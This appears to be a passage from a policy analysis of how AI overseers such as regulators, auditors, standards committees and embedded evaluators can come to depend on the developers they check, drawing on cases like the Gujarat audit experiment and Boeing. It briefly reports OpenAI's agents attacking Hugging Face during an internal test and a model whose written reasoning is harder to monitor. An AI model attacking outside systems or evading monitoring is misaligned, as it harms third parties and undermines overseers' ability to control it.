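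Evidence from other agencies suggests that where staff used to work is a smaller worry than keeping good people. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not. Lucca and colleagues found that 88% of those who joined a bank regulator in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who joined two decades later, and that the best educated left soonest. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their results do not justify a ban on taking jobs in the industry, because talented people might then never join the patent office.

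### Growth as a measure of a good regulator

Britain has no general AI regulator. The competition authority, the data protection regulator, the media regulator Ofcom and others apply their own laws to AI companies, so what ministers expect of regulators in general also affects AI oversight.

Under the Deregulation Act 2015, many British regulators must "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". This *growth duty* took effect in 2017, and the government extended it to Ofcom and the energy and water regulators in 2024. The duty requires regulators to consider the importance of acting only when necessary and in proportion to the problem. Under the official guidance, it does not excuse companies that break the rules, and a regulator can impose a heavy fine and still comply with the duty.

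The duty therefore matters most in borderline cases, where a regulator could justify either decision. If it approves a product, the company may announce new jobs within weeks and a minister may thank the regulator, but nobody sees an accident that a refusal prevented. A regulator whose ministers judge it on growth will probably approve more borderline products, even though it is still legally required to protect the public.

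In October 2024 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, told investors that regulators, especially the competition regulator, had to take growth as seriously as the investors did. Ministers then asked the main regulators for proposals to support growth. In January 2025 ministers replaced Marcus Bokkerink, the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), who had more than half of his five-year term left. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said he had made way for someone who shared the government's strategic direction. His interim successor was Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business.

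The government acted openly, gave a reason and did not publicly ask for a particular decision. Ministers are entitled to want a competition authority that considers investment. But they chose a former manager of a company that the CMA was then examining in an inquiry into cloud computing. An interim chair who wants to stay on also depends on ministers, so he has more reason to please them than a chair with years left to serve.

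It is hard to find a decision about an AI company that the new chair changed. In March 2025, six weeks after Bokkerink left, the CMA concluded that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had not gained enough control over OpenAI. This was in line with the CMA's decisions in the autumn of 2024, when Bokkerink was still chair, to let through Microsoft's deal with the start-up Inflection and the investments by Amazon and Google in Anthropic.

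Some later decisions were tough on large companies. In July 2025 the independent panel members running the cloud inquiry recommended that the CMA prioritise investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft should face special rules. Because the panel was independent, its recommendation is weak evidence about Gurr. In October the CMA designated Google and Apple as having "strategic market status", which lets it impose rules on how they behave.

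The CMA had become more flexible before Bokkerink was removed as chair. In December 2024 it allowed the mobile operators Vodafone and Three to merge in return for promises about investment and prices, although competition authorities usually prefer remedies that need less supervision. That was after Starmer's speech, so political pressure may have affected the CMA while Bokkerink was still in post. His removal may have had more effect on the heads of other regulators, who could see what happened to a colleague ministers thought was not committed enough to growth.

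Three weeks later, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a new team to study criminal uses of AI. The same day, it announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

Renaming the institute does not seem to have weakened its tests of dangerous abilities. In May 2024, before the change, it published results for five models, covering chemistry and biology, hacking, the ability to act independently, and how easily users could get past the safeguards. It still tests these areas, and OpenAI and Anthropic still list vulnerabilities that it finds. The 2024 tests did not cover bias, so the announcement mainly ruled out possible future work on it rather than ending existing tests. People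 who worry mainly about discrimination still lost a potential ally.

### Access and information

A developer can also reward testers and standards writers with data, engineers' time and early access to models, all of which they depend on. In return, the company may see a proposed standard early, explain its objections in private, or supply the first draft.

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024, 13 of them in the United States and the rest in the EU and Britain. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed them a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

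| Channel of influence | Typical example | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Warning officials that regulation would let China win | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding university laboratories | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about a model or its training data | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to admired executives and engineers | 7 |
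| Media capture | Shaping the coverage that officials read | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Supporting candidates who oppose regulation | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more comments than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Slowing down a standards body | 1 |

These numbers show how often experts considered a channel important, which may be a poor guide to how often it changed a decision. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about their influence. They said little about enforcement, probably because there were hardly any rules to enforce. The researchers left private threats out of their discussion because they considered them less relevant to the United States. A similar survey today would probably have to include them because of the campaign against Alex Bores.

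Status and information management are the forms of influence that are hardest to distinguish from honest expertise. One interviewee described a congressional hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime. They mixed useful information with points that suited the company, and legislators could not easily tell the two apart. Officials who depend on AI developers to explain the developers' models have the same problem.

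Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, see more cause for alarm. They searched news articles about large AI events for known patterns of corporate influence and identified 27 of them. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* compares these patterns to the methods of tobacco, drug and oil companies. But journalists tend to write about the most visible lobbying, and an article about an attempt to influence a law does not show that the attempt changed the law.

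### Who sat at the drafting table for the Code

The most detailed complaints about access concern the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. Thirteen experts began drafting it in September 2024, with comments from about 1,000 participants. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation based on interviews and lobbying papers. They found that model makers, including 15 US companies such as Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, had attended dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. According to Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, other participants were mostly limited to voting on questions with emojis in an online tool.

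The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. This seems inconsistent with the separate workshops, unless he meant the process as a whole. The Commission had a legitimate reason to hold them, since model makers know best whether a proposed test is feasible and would have to follow the Code. The Tech Policy Press article *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* makes the more serious allegation that a few leading US companies had private meetings and were the only ones to see the latest version of the text. Their expertise on testing would not explain why other participants had to comment on an older draft.

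The campaigners also objected to the consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the campaigners told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that these firms had conflicts of interest. A consultancy that hopes for contracts from AI companies has much the same incentive as an official who hopes for a job at one.

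Companies argued for a weaker text. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, and said the draft threatened innovation in the EU. Because signing was voluntary, companies could also threaten not to sign, which would leave the Commission with a code that nobody followed. They did not get everything they wanted, and Meta refused to sign the final version. The MEP Brando Benifei told IAPP that model makers had won "important concessions", but that MEPs had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright (*European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI Code of Practice*).

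### Seats on the standards committee

A company that follows a *harmonised standard*, a technical standard written at the Commission's request, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of EU law. Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these standards for high-risk AI systems in a joint committee called JTC 21. They do not publish a list of the committee's members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) gives figures for 143 people who described themselves as involved, mostly on LinkedIn. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

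These figures are approximate, because consultants and company staff may be more likely than others to advertise such work online. More than half of the company representatives came from European companies and nearly a quarter from US ones. Seat counts also understate the influence of a large company, because it can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who supported the same position and turned out to have the same line manager.

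The Commission accepted that industry had a majority, but told the group that this was a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that civil society had more experts in this work than in the work on other safety laws. An Oracle executive wrote on LinkedIn that the company would help make standards ethical, trustworthy and accessible to all. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that global companies preferred European standards to be close to international ones, and that many participants favoured best practice over enforceable requirements.

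The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) describes transparency as a key principle of standardisation and points to the standards bodies' code of conduct. The campaigners say the same code forbids participants to reveal who else attends. They complained to the Ombudsman, who raised the matter with the Commission's president in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports that the researchers Karen Yeung and Shaw want the Commission to issue "common specifications" itself where standards cause serious political disagreement. That would make it clearer who is responsible, but the Commission would still need engineers, and Washington would find it easier to threaten the Commission than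 a private committee.

Industry's majority does not show that companies delayed the standards on purpose. Only one of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that companies might be obstructing standards bodies.

### Why leading laboratories ask for strict rules

Some companies ask for stricter rules, and critics suspect that they want to burden their competitors. A compliance programme that costs €5 million a year takes 0.025% of turnover at a company with a turnover of €20 billion, but 10% at a start-up with €50 million. An overseer that adopts a rule requiring such a programme may believe it is standing up to the industry while it protects the industry's largest companies.

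Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that many views about AI safety were "very genuinely held". But he also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable, and he warned against letting companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke of King's College London found the timing of calls to slow down development suspicious, because cheap Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American ones. A Mozilla report from September 2026 estimated that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American models.

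The companies have real incidents to worry about, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. OpenAI also disclosed that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which was unlikely to help sales. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues offered other explanations. One thought some companies sincerely put public safety first. Another suspected large companies wanted to turn their existing practices into law, so that they would have little to change while their competitors caught up. A third said barriers to entry were irrelevant because a training run costs a billion dollars, which already keeps out most newcomers.

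Predictability is another possible motive. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026, after the restrictions on Anthropic's models and the delay to GPT-5.6, executives who had supported deregulation told Politico that the administration's improvised approach did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. They now wanted a formal framework. A company can want one simply to know when it can release a product, even if it cares little about safety or its rivals.

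The content of a proposal is better evidence of a company's motives than the speeches that accompany it. Anthropic endorsed California's 2025 law on advanced models, which reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a law does little to hurt start-ups, although Anthropic already did much of what it required. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic have warned US policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models, and restrictions on those would fall almost entirely on competitors. These warnings may still be correct, since the US testing center found that one such model would help users develop software exploits.

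The laboratories don't act as a bloc either. Anthropic funded one side of the campaign over Bores, and OpenAI's president funded the other. An official who receives a proposal from any laboratory could ask it to estimate what the proposal would cost it and its smaller competitors, and then ask those competitors the same question.

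## Overseers whom the developer appoints or pays

An outside auditor can depend on a developer even if nobody threatens its staff or offers them jobs, because the developer usually hires the auditor and can replace it. This arrangement makes commercial sense, since developers have trade secrets to protect and an auditor that already knows their systems works faster. But it also gives the auditor reasons to write a mild report.

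### How the dependence works

An auditor depends on the developer even before the audit begins, because the developer chooses whom to hire. A developer that wants an easy audit can ask several firms for proposals and hire the least demanding one, without mentioning the result it hopes for. Firms soon learn which proposals win contracts. Strict firms lose business, so the average audit becomes more lenient even if no auditor lowers its standards.

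Once hired, the auditor sees what the developer chooses to show it. If the developer leaves out the transcripts of a test that went wrong, the auditor can truthfully report that it found nothing alarming. The auditor can ask for more, but it has limited time and may not know what is missing.

Banning fees that depend on an audit's result solves only part of the problem, because the auditor also cares about future fees. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for four more years. A harsh report raises the chance that the developer replaces it immediately from 10% to 60%. The report then costs the auditor $2 million in expected profit, even though its fee for the report doesn't depend on the findings. An auditor with hundreds of clients could absorb that loss, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models.

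The contract may also let the developer remove confidential material before publication. Readers then cannot tell whether a missing passage described a trade secret, an embarrassing failure, or both.

An auditor that hides a serious problem risks its reputation, which should make it more careful. But that risk is small if outsiders rarely discover what an auditor missed.

### The Gujarat experiment

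The best evidence on how to reduce this dependence comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. They reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the state had been required to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and sent their measurements to the regulator.

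Auditors already needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random, assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the researchers also paid for accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per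 audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To find out how honest ordinary audits were, the researchers also had readings repeated at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

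Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to between 5% and 6% of readings. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the factories in the new system, so the improvement did not come only from more honest audit firms joining the scheme.

Average pollution was also lower at factories under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits, and the dirtiest factories had improved most. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so these had the most to lose from an honest report. The threat was credible, since the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten in the year before the experiment.

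Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and also accept a side payment from the factory, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients if auditors were not randomly assigned.

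AI evaluation would be harder to reform in this way. A second engineer can check a reading by measuring the same chimney again, but competent evaluators may disagree in good faith about whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Few organisations can evaluate the newest AI models, whereas 42 audit firms were working in the first year of the Gujarat experiment. Gujarat also had a regulator ready to act on the audits, which is why more honest audits made its factories cleaner.

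### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

In American aircraft manufacturing, the companies' own employees do much of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises these employees to approve designs and tests on its behalf, while the manufacturer continues to pay them. In the years around the launch of its 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, and the FAA office that supervised them had roughly 45 staff. Under an older system, the FAA appointed such employees itself and dealt with them directly, but under the newer one Boeing selected them and they reported to Boeing managers.

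Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. A US House committee investigated, and its final report, published in 2020, cites an internal Boeing survey from 2016. In that survey, 39% of the employees who represented the FAA said they had experienced potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

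The committee describes a 2013 discussion at Boeing about presenting MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a new function might require more certification work and pilot training. One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed to this. But the committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, so putting government employees in charge would not have solved everything.

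There is a practical argument for using the manufacturer's staff. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Boeing's engineers also knew the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA.

Congress kept the system but changed it in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts for it and assign its own advisers to them. Managers who interfere with these employees' work risk fines, and manufacturers may not stop the employees from talking to the FAA. But Boeing still pays these employees, and in 2024 an expert panel set up under the Act found that managers could still use decisions about pay and furloughs to retaliate against them, although Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference by reorganising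 the unit.

### What AI evaluators may see and publish

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), one of the best-known AI evaluators, is a nonprofit that tests advanced models and reviews developers' safety claims. It has long said that it does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, and in August 2026 it reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months. It is therefore less likely than a small consultancy to need a particular developer's money, but it still needs developers to give it access. A post titled *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. How much auditing or oversight it could take on would depend partly on whether companies wanted it to and gave it access.

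When METR reviewed one Anthropic risk report, the company showed it an unredacted internal review and evidence from the company's own tests. METR asked Anthropic to confirm some of the assumptions its assessment depended on, but METR (2025) could not publish the answers, so readers had to trust that the answers were good enough. For a later report, METR (2026) published its original review, a version updated for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and an account of the differences. Readers could see how METR's opinion had changed after its discussions with the company.

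METR's most difficult case so far was probably the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which it investigated with Redwood Research, another nonprofit. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story from 13 October 2026, reports that a planned two-day visit to OpenAI grew to six days over three visits. The investigators had noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

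OpenAI then removed non-public information from the report, and the investigators edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing from the company. They stood by their findings, praised the access they eventually received, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. But they acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. OpenAI did not need to threaten them to have this effect. Their worry was reasonable, since a very blunt report might be the last one that any developer allowed.

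### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar promise within days. But two people who spoke anonymously to Reuters said that on 5 October both companies were still asking for strict control over publication. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Proposed precautions included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working for two developers at once.

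Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. A contract that Reuters saw barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

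Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR this kind of access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto the findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

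Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and publication rights afterwards. Starting cautiously with a new partner is sensible, but SecureBio has a reason to be gentle in its review because Anthropic will decide soon afterwards whether to move it up a tier. Anthropic can also block the review.

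Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the developer they examine. That rule does not exclude other commercial ties. Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, which also partners with Anthropic to sell services based on Claude models. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but bad news about Claude could hurt its sales of those services.

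METR's terms deal well with publication, and its other funding reduces the problem of payment. But Anthropic chose METR and, as far as is publicly known, could end the arrangement. The six evaluators may also come to see the people they work beside as colleagues or future employers. The October reports do not name any team with comparable access at OpenAI.

More than 200 researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter with minimum conditions for such work. They want evaluators to have control over their findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation. A developer can agree to the first two in a contract, but it can't easily offer credible protection from its own retaliation.

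### The White House accord and the state bills

The voluntary White House accord requires even less. Trump called it "almost a constitution", according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026), but it is one page long and doesn't specify how outside reviews should work. Anthropic could meet the commitment by giving METR wide access, while another signatory could hire a consultancy to check some paperwork. The accord includes none of the changes that the researchers made in Gujarat. Companies choose their own auditors, there is no central pool, and nobody has to repeat the auditors' tests.

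The board committees the companies promised have a similar weakness, because directors also have duties to shareholders, who may lose a lot of money if a release is late. A committee would be more independent if someone other than the chief executive chose its members and it could publish its disagreements with management.

Some state legislators have tried to define who counts as an independent auditor. California's SB 813, in its 2025 version, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries and damage. The attorney general could have withdrawn the designation if a change compromised a body's independence from the AI industry, so very close ties would have been risky for the certifier. But developers would still have had a strong reason to look for the most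 lenient certifier, because the legal protection was valuable.

Another California bill, AB 1405, was simpler. Its 2025 version would have required auditors of AI systems to enrol with a state agency and allowed the public to report misconduct by them. A register helps people find out about bad auditors, but it does not change who hires auditors.

Developers also lobby over such bills. In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported an AI safety bill, while OpenAI objected to its AI provisions and suggested a requirement closer to one in an Illinois bill, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. An auditor may therefore work for a company that helped decide what the audit must cover.

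### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had privately shown congressional staff a draft federal law on AI safety. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises the report. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly examine developers and their most advanced models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found certain kinds of imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

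The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, but no other federal agency could suspend it. The judge could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not stop a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents that leading laboratories recently disclosed had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

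Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, explained that an evaluator's assessment would support the department's request to the court. A developer that found a lenient evaluator could therefore weaken the government's case before the government knew it had a case. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, points out that the evaluator might be the government's only source of information inside the laboratory.

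Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but criticised the lack of government licensing for auditors. In comments collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he predicts that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Much the same happened in Gujarat, even though auditors there needed certificates, so licensing alone might not be enough. Bullock preferred Anthropic's draft to the rival FRONTIER Act in two respects: auditors would work for developers continuously and have better access to information.

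He also saw that a president who disliked a company could abuse the government's emergency powers, which might be a reason to limit them. Anthropic has more reason than most developers to worry about this after the June restrictions on its best models. But the same limits would protect every other developer, including careless ones.

The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic had asked Congress not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, argued that the draft was weaker than Anthropic's June proposals and did not meet that condition. Others thought the draft was too strict. iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that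 the draft's definition of an advanced model could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups.

Cimino responded on 18 October that the draft put earlier ideas into legal language, did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and took its damage threshold from California law. He promised to revise the section on state laws, look again at the threshold, and propose requirements for evaluators. Anthropic was also considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping". It had not published a final version by 22 October, and on 5 November Baker Botts still described the bill as an early, private draft.

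### Paying private regulators to be thorough

A government could also pay the overseers itself. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which the government licenses private regulators and every AI developer has to use one. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tests. In the main example, good tests cost a regulator 1 and catch an unsafe developer 60% of the time, while a regulator that doesn't invest spends nothing and catches no unsafe developers. Developers can see whether their regulator has invested before they decide whether to take precautions.

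The government cannot tell the two kinds apart. If it pays them all the same amount, they all do better by being careless. Bova and colleagues therefore compare two other schemes. Under a *bounty*, the government pays a regulator only for catching unsafe developers. Under a *vigilant incentive*, it pays every regulator but takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe developer. With a payment of 1.2, regulators earn the following:

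| Developers' behaviour | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, careless | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because of the developers in the bottom row, who adapt to their regulator. When they see a thorough regulator, they take precautions, so the regulator catches nobody and loses the 1 it spent. It then stops investing, and the developers stop taking precautions. A larger bounty would not help, since a thorough regulator would still catch nobody.

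Under the vigilant incentive, a thorough regulator keeps its payment because its clients behave safely, while a careless one must return it. This gives regulators a reason to invest in being thorough. If careless regulators catch nobody, the payment only needs to exceed the extra cost of thoroughness.

Even this scheme does not keep every regulator thorough. If all developers are safe whatever happens, a careless regulator earns more than a thorough one (1.2 against 0.2), so some regulators relax and unsafe developers can return. If all developers are unsafe, even a thorough regulator misses too many of them for its investment to be worthwhile. By the model's formula, the payment would have to exceed about 2.8 to change that. Bova and colleagues warn that much larger payments would also make regulators thorough where the risk is low, which would slow harmless work.

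The vigilant scheme depends on the government finding out later which developers were unsafe. In Gujarat, the repeat checks provided comparable information within days. An unsafe AI model might cause no visible harm for years, or it might cause so much harm that a refund from its regulator would hardly matter. The government would need its own testers to look for missed problems, and Bova and colleagues agree that the market cannot replace them.

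The model also simplifies in ways that favour private regulation. It matches each developer with a regulator, so developers cannot choose a lenient one. It has 50 developers that gradually copy their more successful competitors, whereas only a few companies build the most advanced models, and they probably plan further ahead. The results are a good argument against relying on bounties, but they do not show that an auditor can stay independent when the developer it audits chooses it.

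### Boards that approve their own company's rules

Within a company, the people who apply a safety standard may also be able to change it. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development of more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

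Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could have raised it in 2023, when it made the promise. By the time it changed the policy, it had much more to lose from a pause. The new policy relies more on published plans and risk reports, including the kind that METR reviews, so outsiders may learn more about the company's decisions even though it has promised less.

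Anthropic's board of directors could have refused the change. Under the policy, the board approves revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and can appoint a majority of the directors. The trustees could have objected and later appointed different directors, but consultation did not give them a veto. No regulator had to agree. California's 2025 law on advanced models requires large developers to publish and justify major changes to their safety frameworks, but not to get the state's permission.

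OpenAI has given its Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, the power to delay or stop the release of a model. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments to preserve this power. The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. Kolter is not on the for-profit company's board, but most of the foundation's other directors are. In November 2025 he declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

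After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, Axios reported. It had good reason to, because its 2025 framework required most safeguards only before a model's release, and the agents had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks, at a real cost to the company, so the revision did not begin as an attempt to ease its engineers' work.

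OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. Managers would decide whether that condition applied, and Kolter's committee could overrule them. The attorneys general can hold OpenAI to its promises about the committee's powers, but as far as is publicly known, OpenAI does not need their approval for a new framework. If managers want to keep such a clause in the new rules, the committee is probably the last body that can make them remove it.

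## What pressure did to enforcement in other fields

AI overseers are too new for anyone to measure what years of pressure do to them. Regulators of advertising, accounting, nuclear power, banks and medicines have longer records, and some came under heavy pressure while rewriting their rules.

### Measuring strictness

Researchers who study enforcement mostly rely on five measures, and pressure can distort each of them.

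| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inspections | How hard the overseer looks | A brief visit counts as much as a thorough one |
| Time to action | How fast a finding leads to a decision | A fast decision may be a careless one |
| Size of sanctions | How heavy the consequence is | One huge fine can hide many dropped cases |
| Wrongly passed cases | How often the overseer approves something that breaks the standard | Somebody has to check the case again |
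| Later harm | Whether the public was protected | Harm may take years to appear and has other causes |

The number of penalties is the easiest figure to find and probably the hardest to interpret. Suppose 40 of 200 factories break a rule and inspectors catch half of them, so the regulator issues 20 fines. The next year it issues only 10. Perhaps the fines worked, and only 20 factories now break the rule. Perhaps 40 still break it, but inspectors catch only a quarter of them. Or perhaps 80 now break it, and inspectors catch one in eight. The regulator would report 10 fines in all three cases.

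An independent second check can tell them apart, as the repeat readings in Gujarat did. Where nobody makes such checks, researchers look for cases where two overseers judge the same company, or where one overseer makes similar decisions under different levels of pressure.

### Congress and the rules on children's advertising

In April 1978 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, proposed rules for television advertising to children. One option was to ban all advertising on programmes with many viewers under eight, because children that young do not understand that advertisements are meant to sell them something. Another was to ban advertisements for the most sugary foods on programmes for older children. Broadcasters and makers of cereals, sweets and toys campaigned against the plan. They had unexpected allies, including the Washington Post, which warned in an editorial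 that the FTC would become a "national nanny".

Congress threatened the FTC's budget and powers in 1979 and 1980. It let the agency's funding lapse, so the FTC closed for a day on 1 May 1980. Later that month President Carter signed a law that barred the FTC from using unfairness as the basis for its proposed rule on advertising to children. The law also cut off money for cases like the FTC's attempt to cancel the Formica trademark, and it let Congress veto future FTC rules, a power that a Supreme Court ruling ended in 1983.

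The FTC dropped the children's advertising rule in 1981. Its staff still thought young children could not judge advertisements properly, but saw no workable way to protect them, because a ban would also have affected programmes that adults watch. Congress still bars the FTC from issuing a similar rule.

The effect on day-to-day enforcement is harder to establish. The FTC continued to pursue individual misleading advertisements for toys, but its staff shrank from about 1,700 in 1980 to about 900 by the end of the decade, so it could pursue fewer cases. Most of that reduction happened under President Reagan, whose first FTC chairman, James Miller, thought the agency had gone too far. Reagan had won election promising less regulation, and he would probably have cut the FTC even if it had never taken on cereal advertising.

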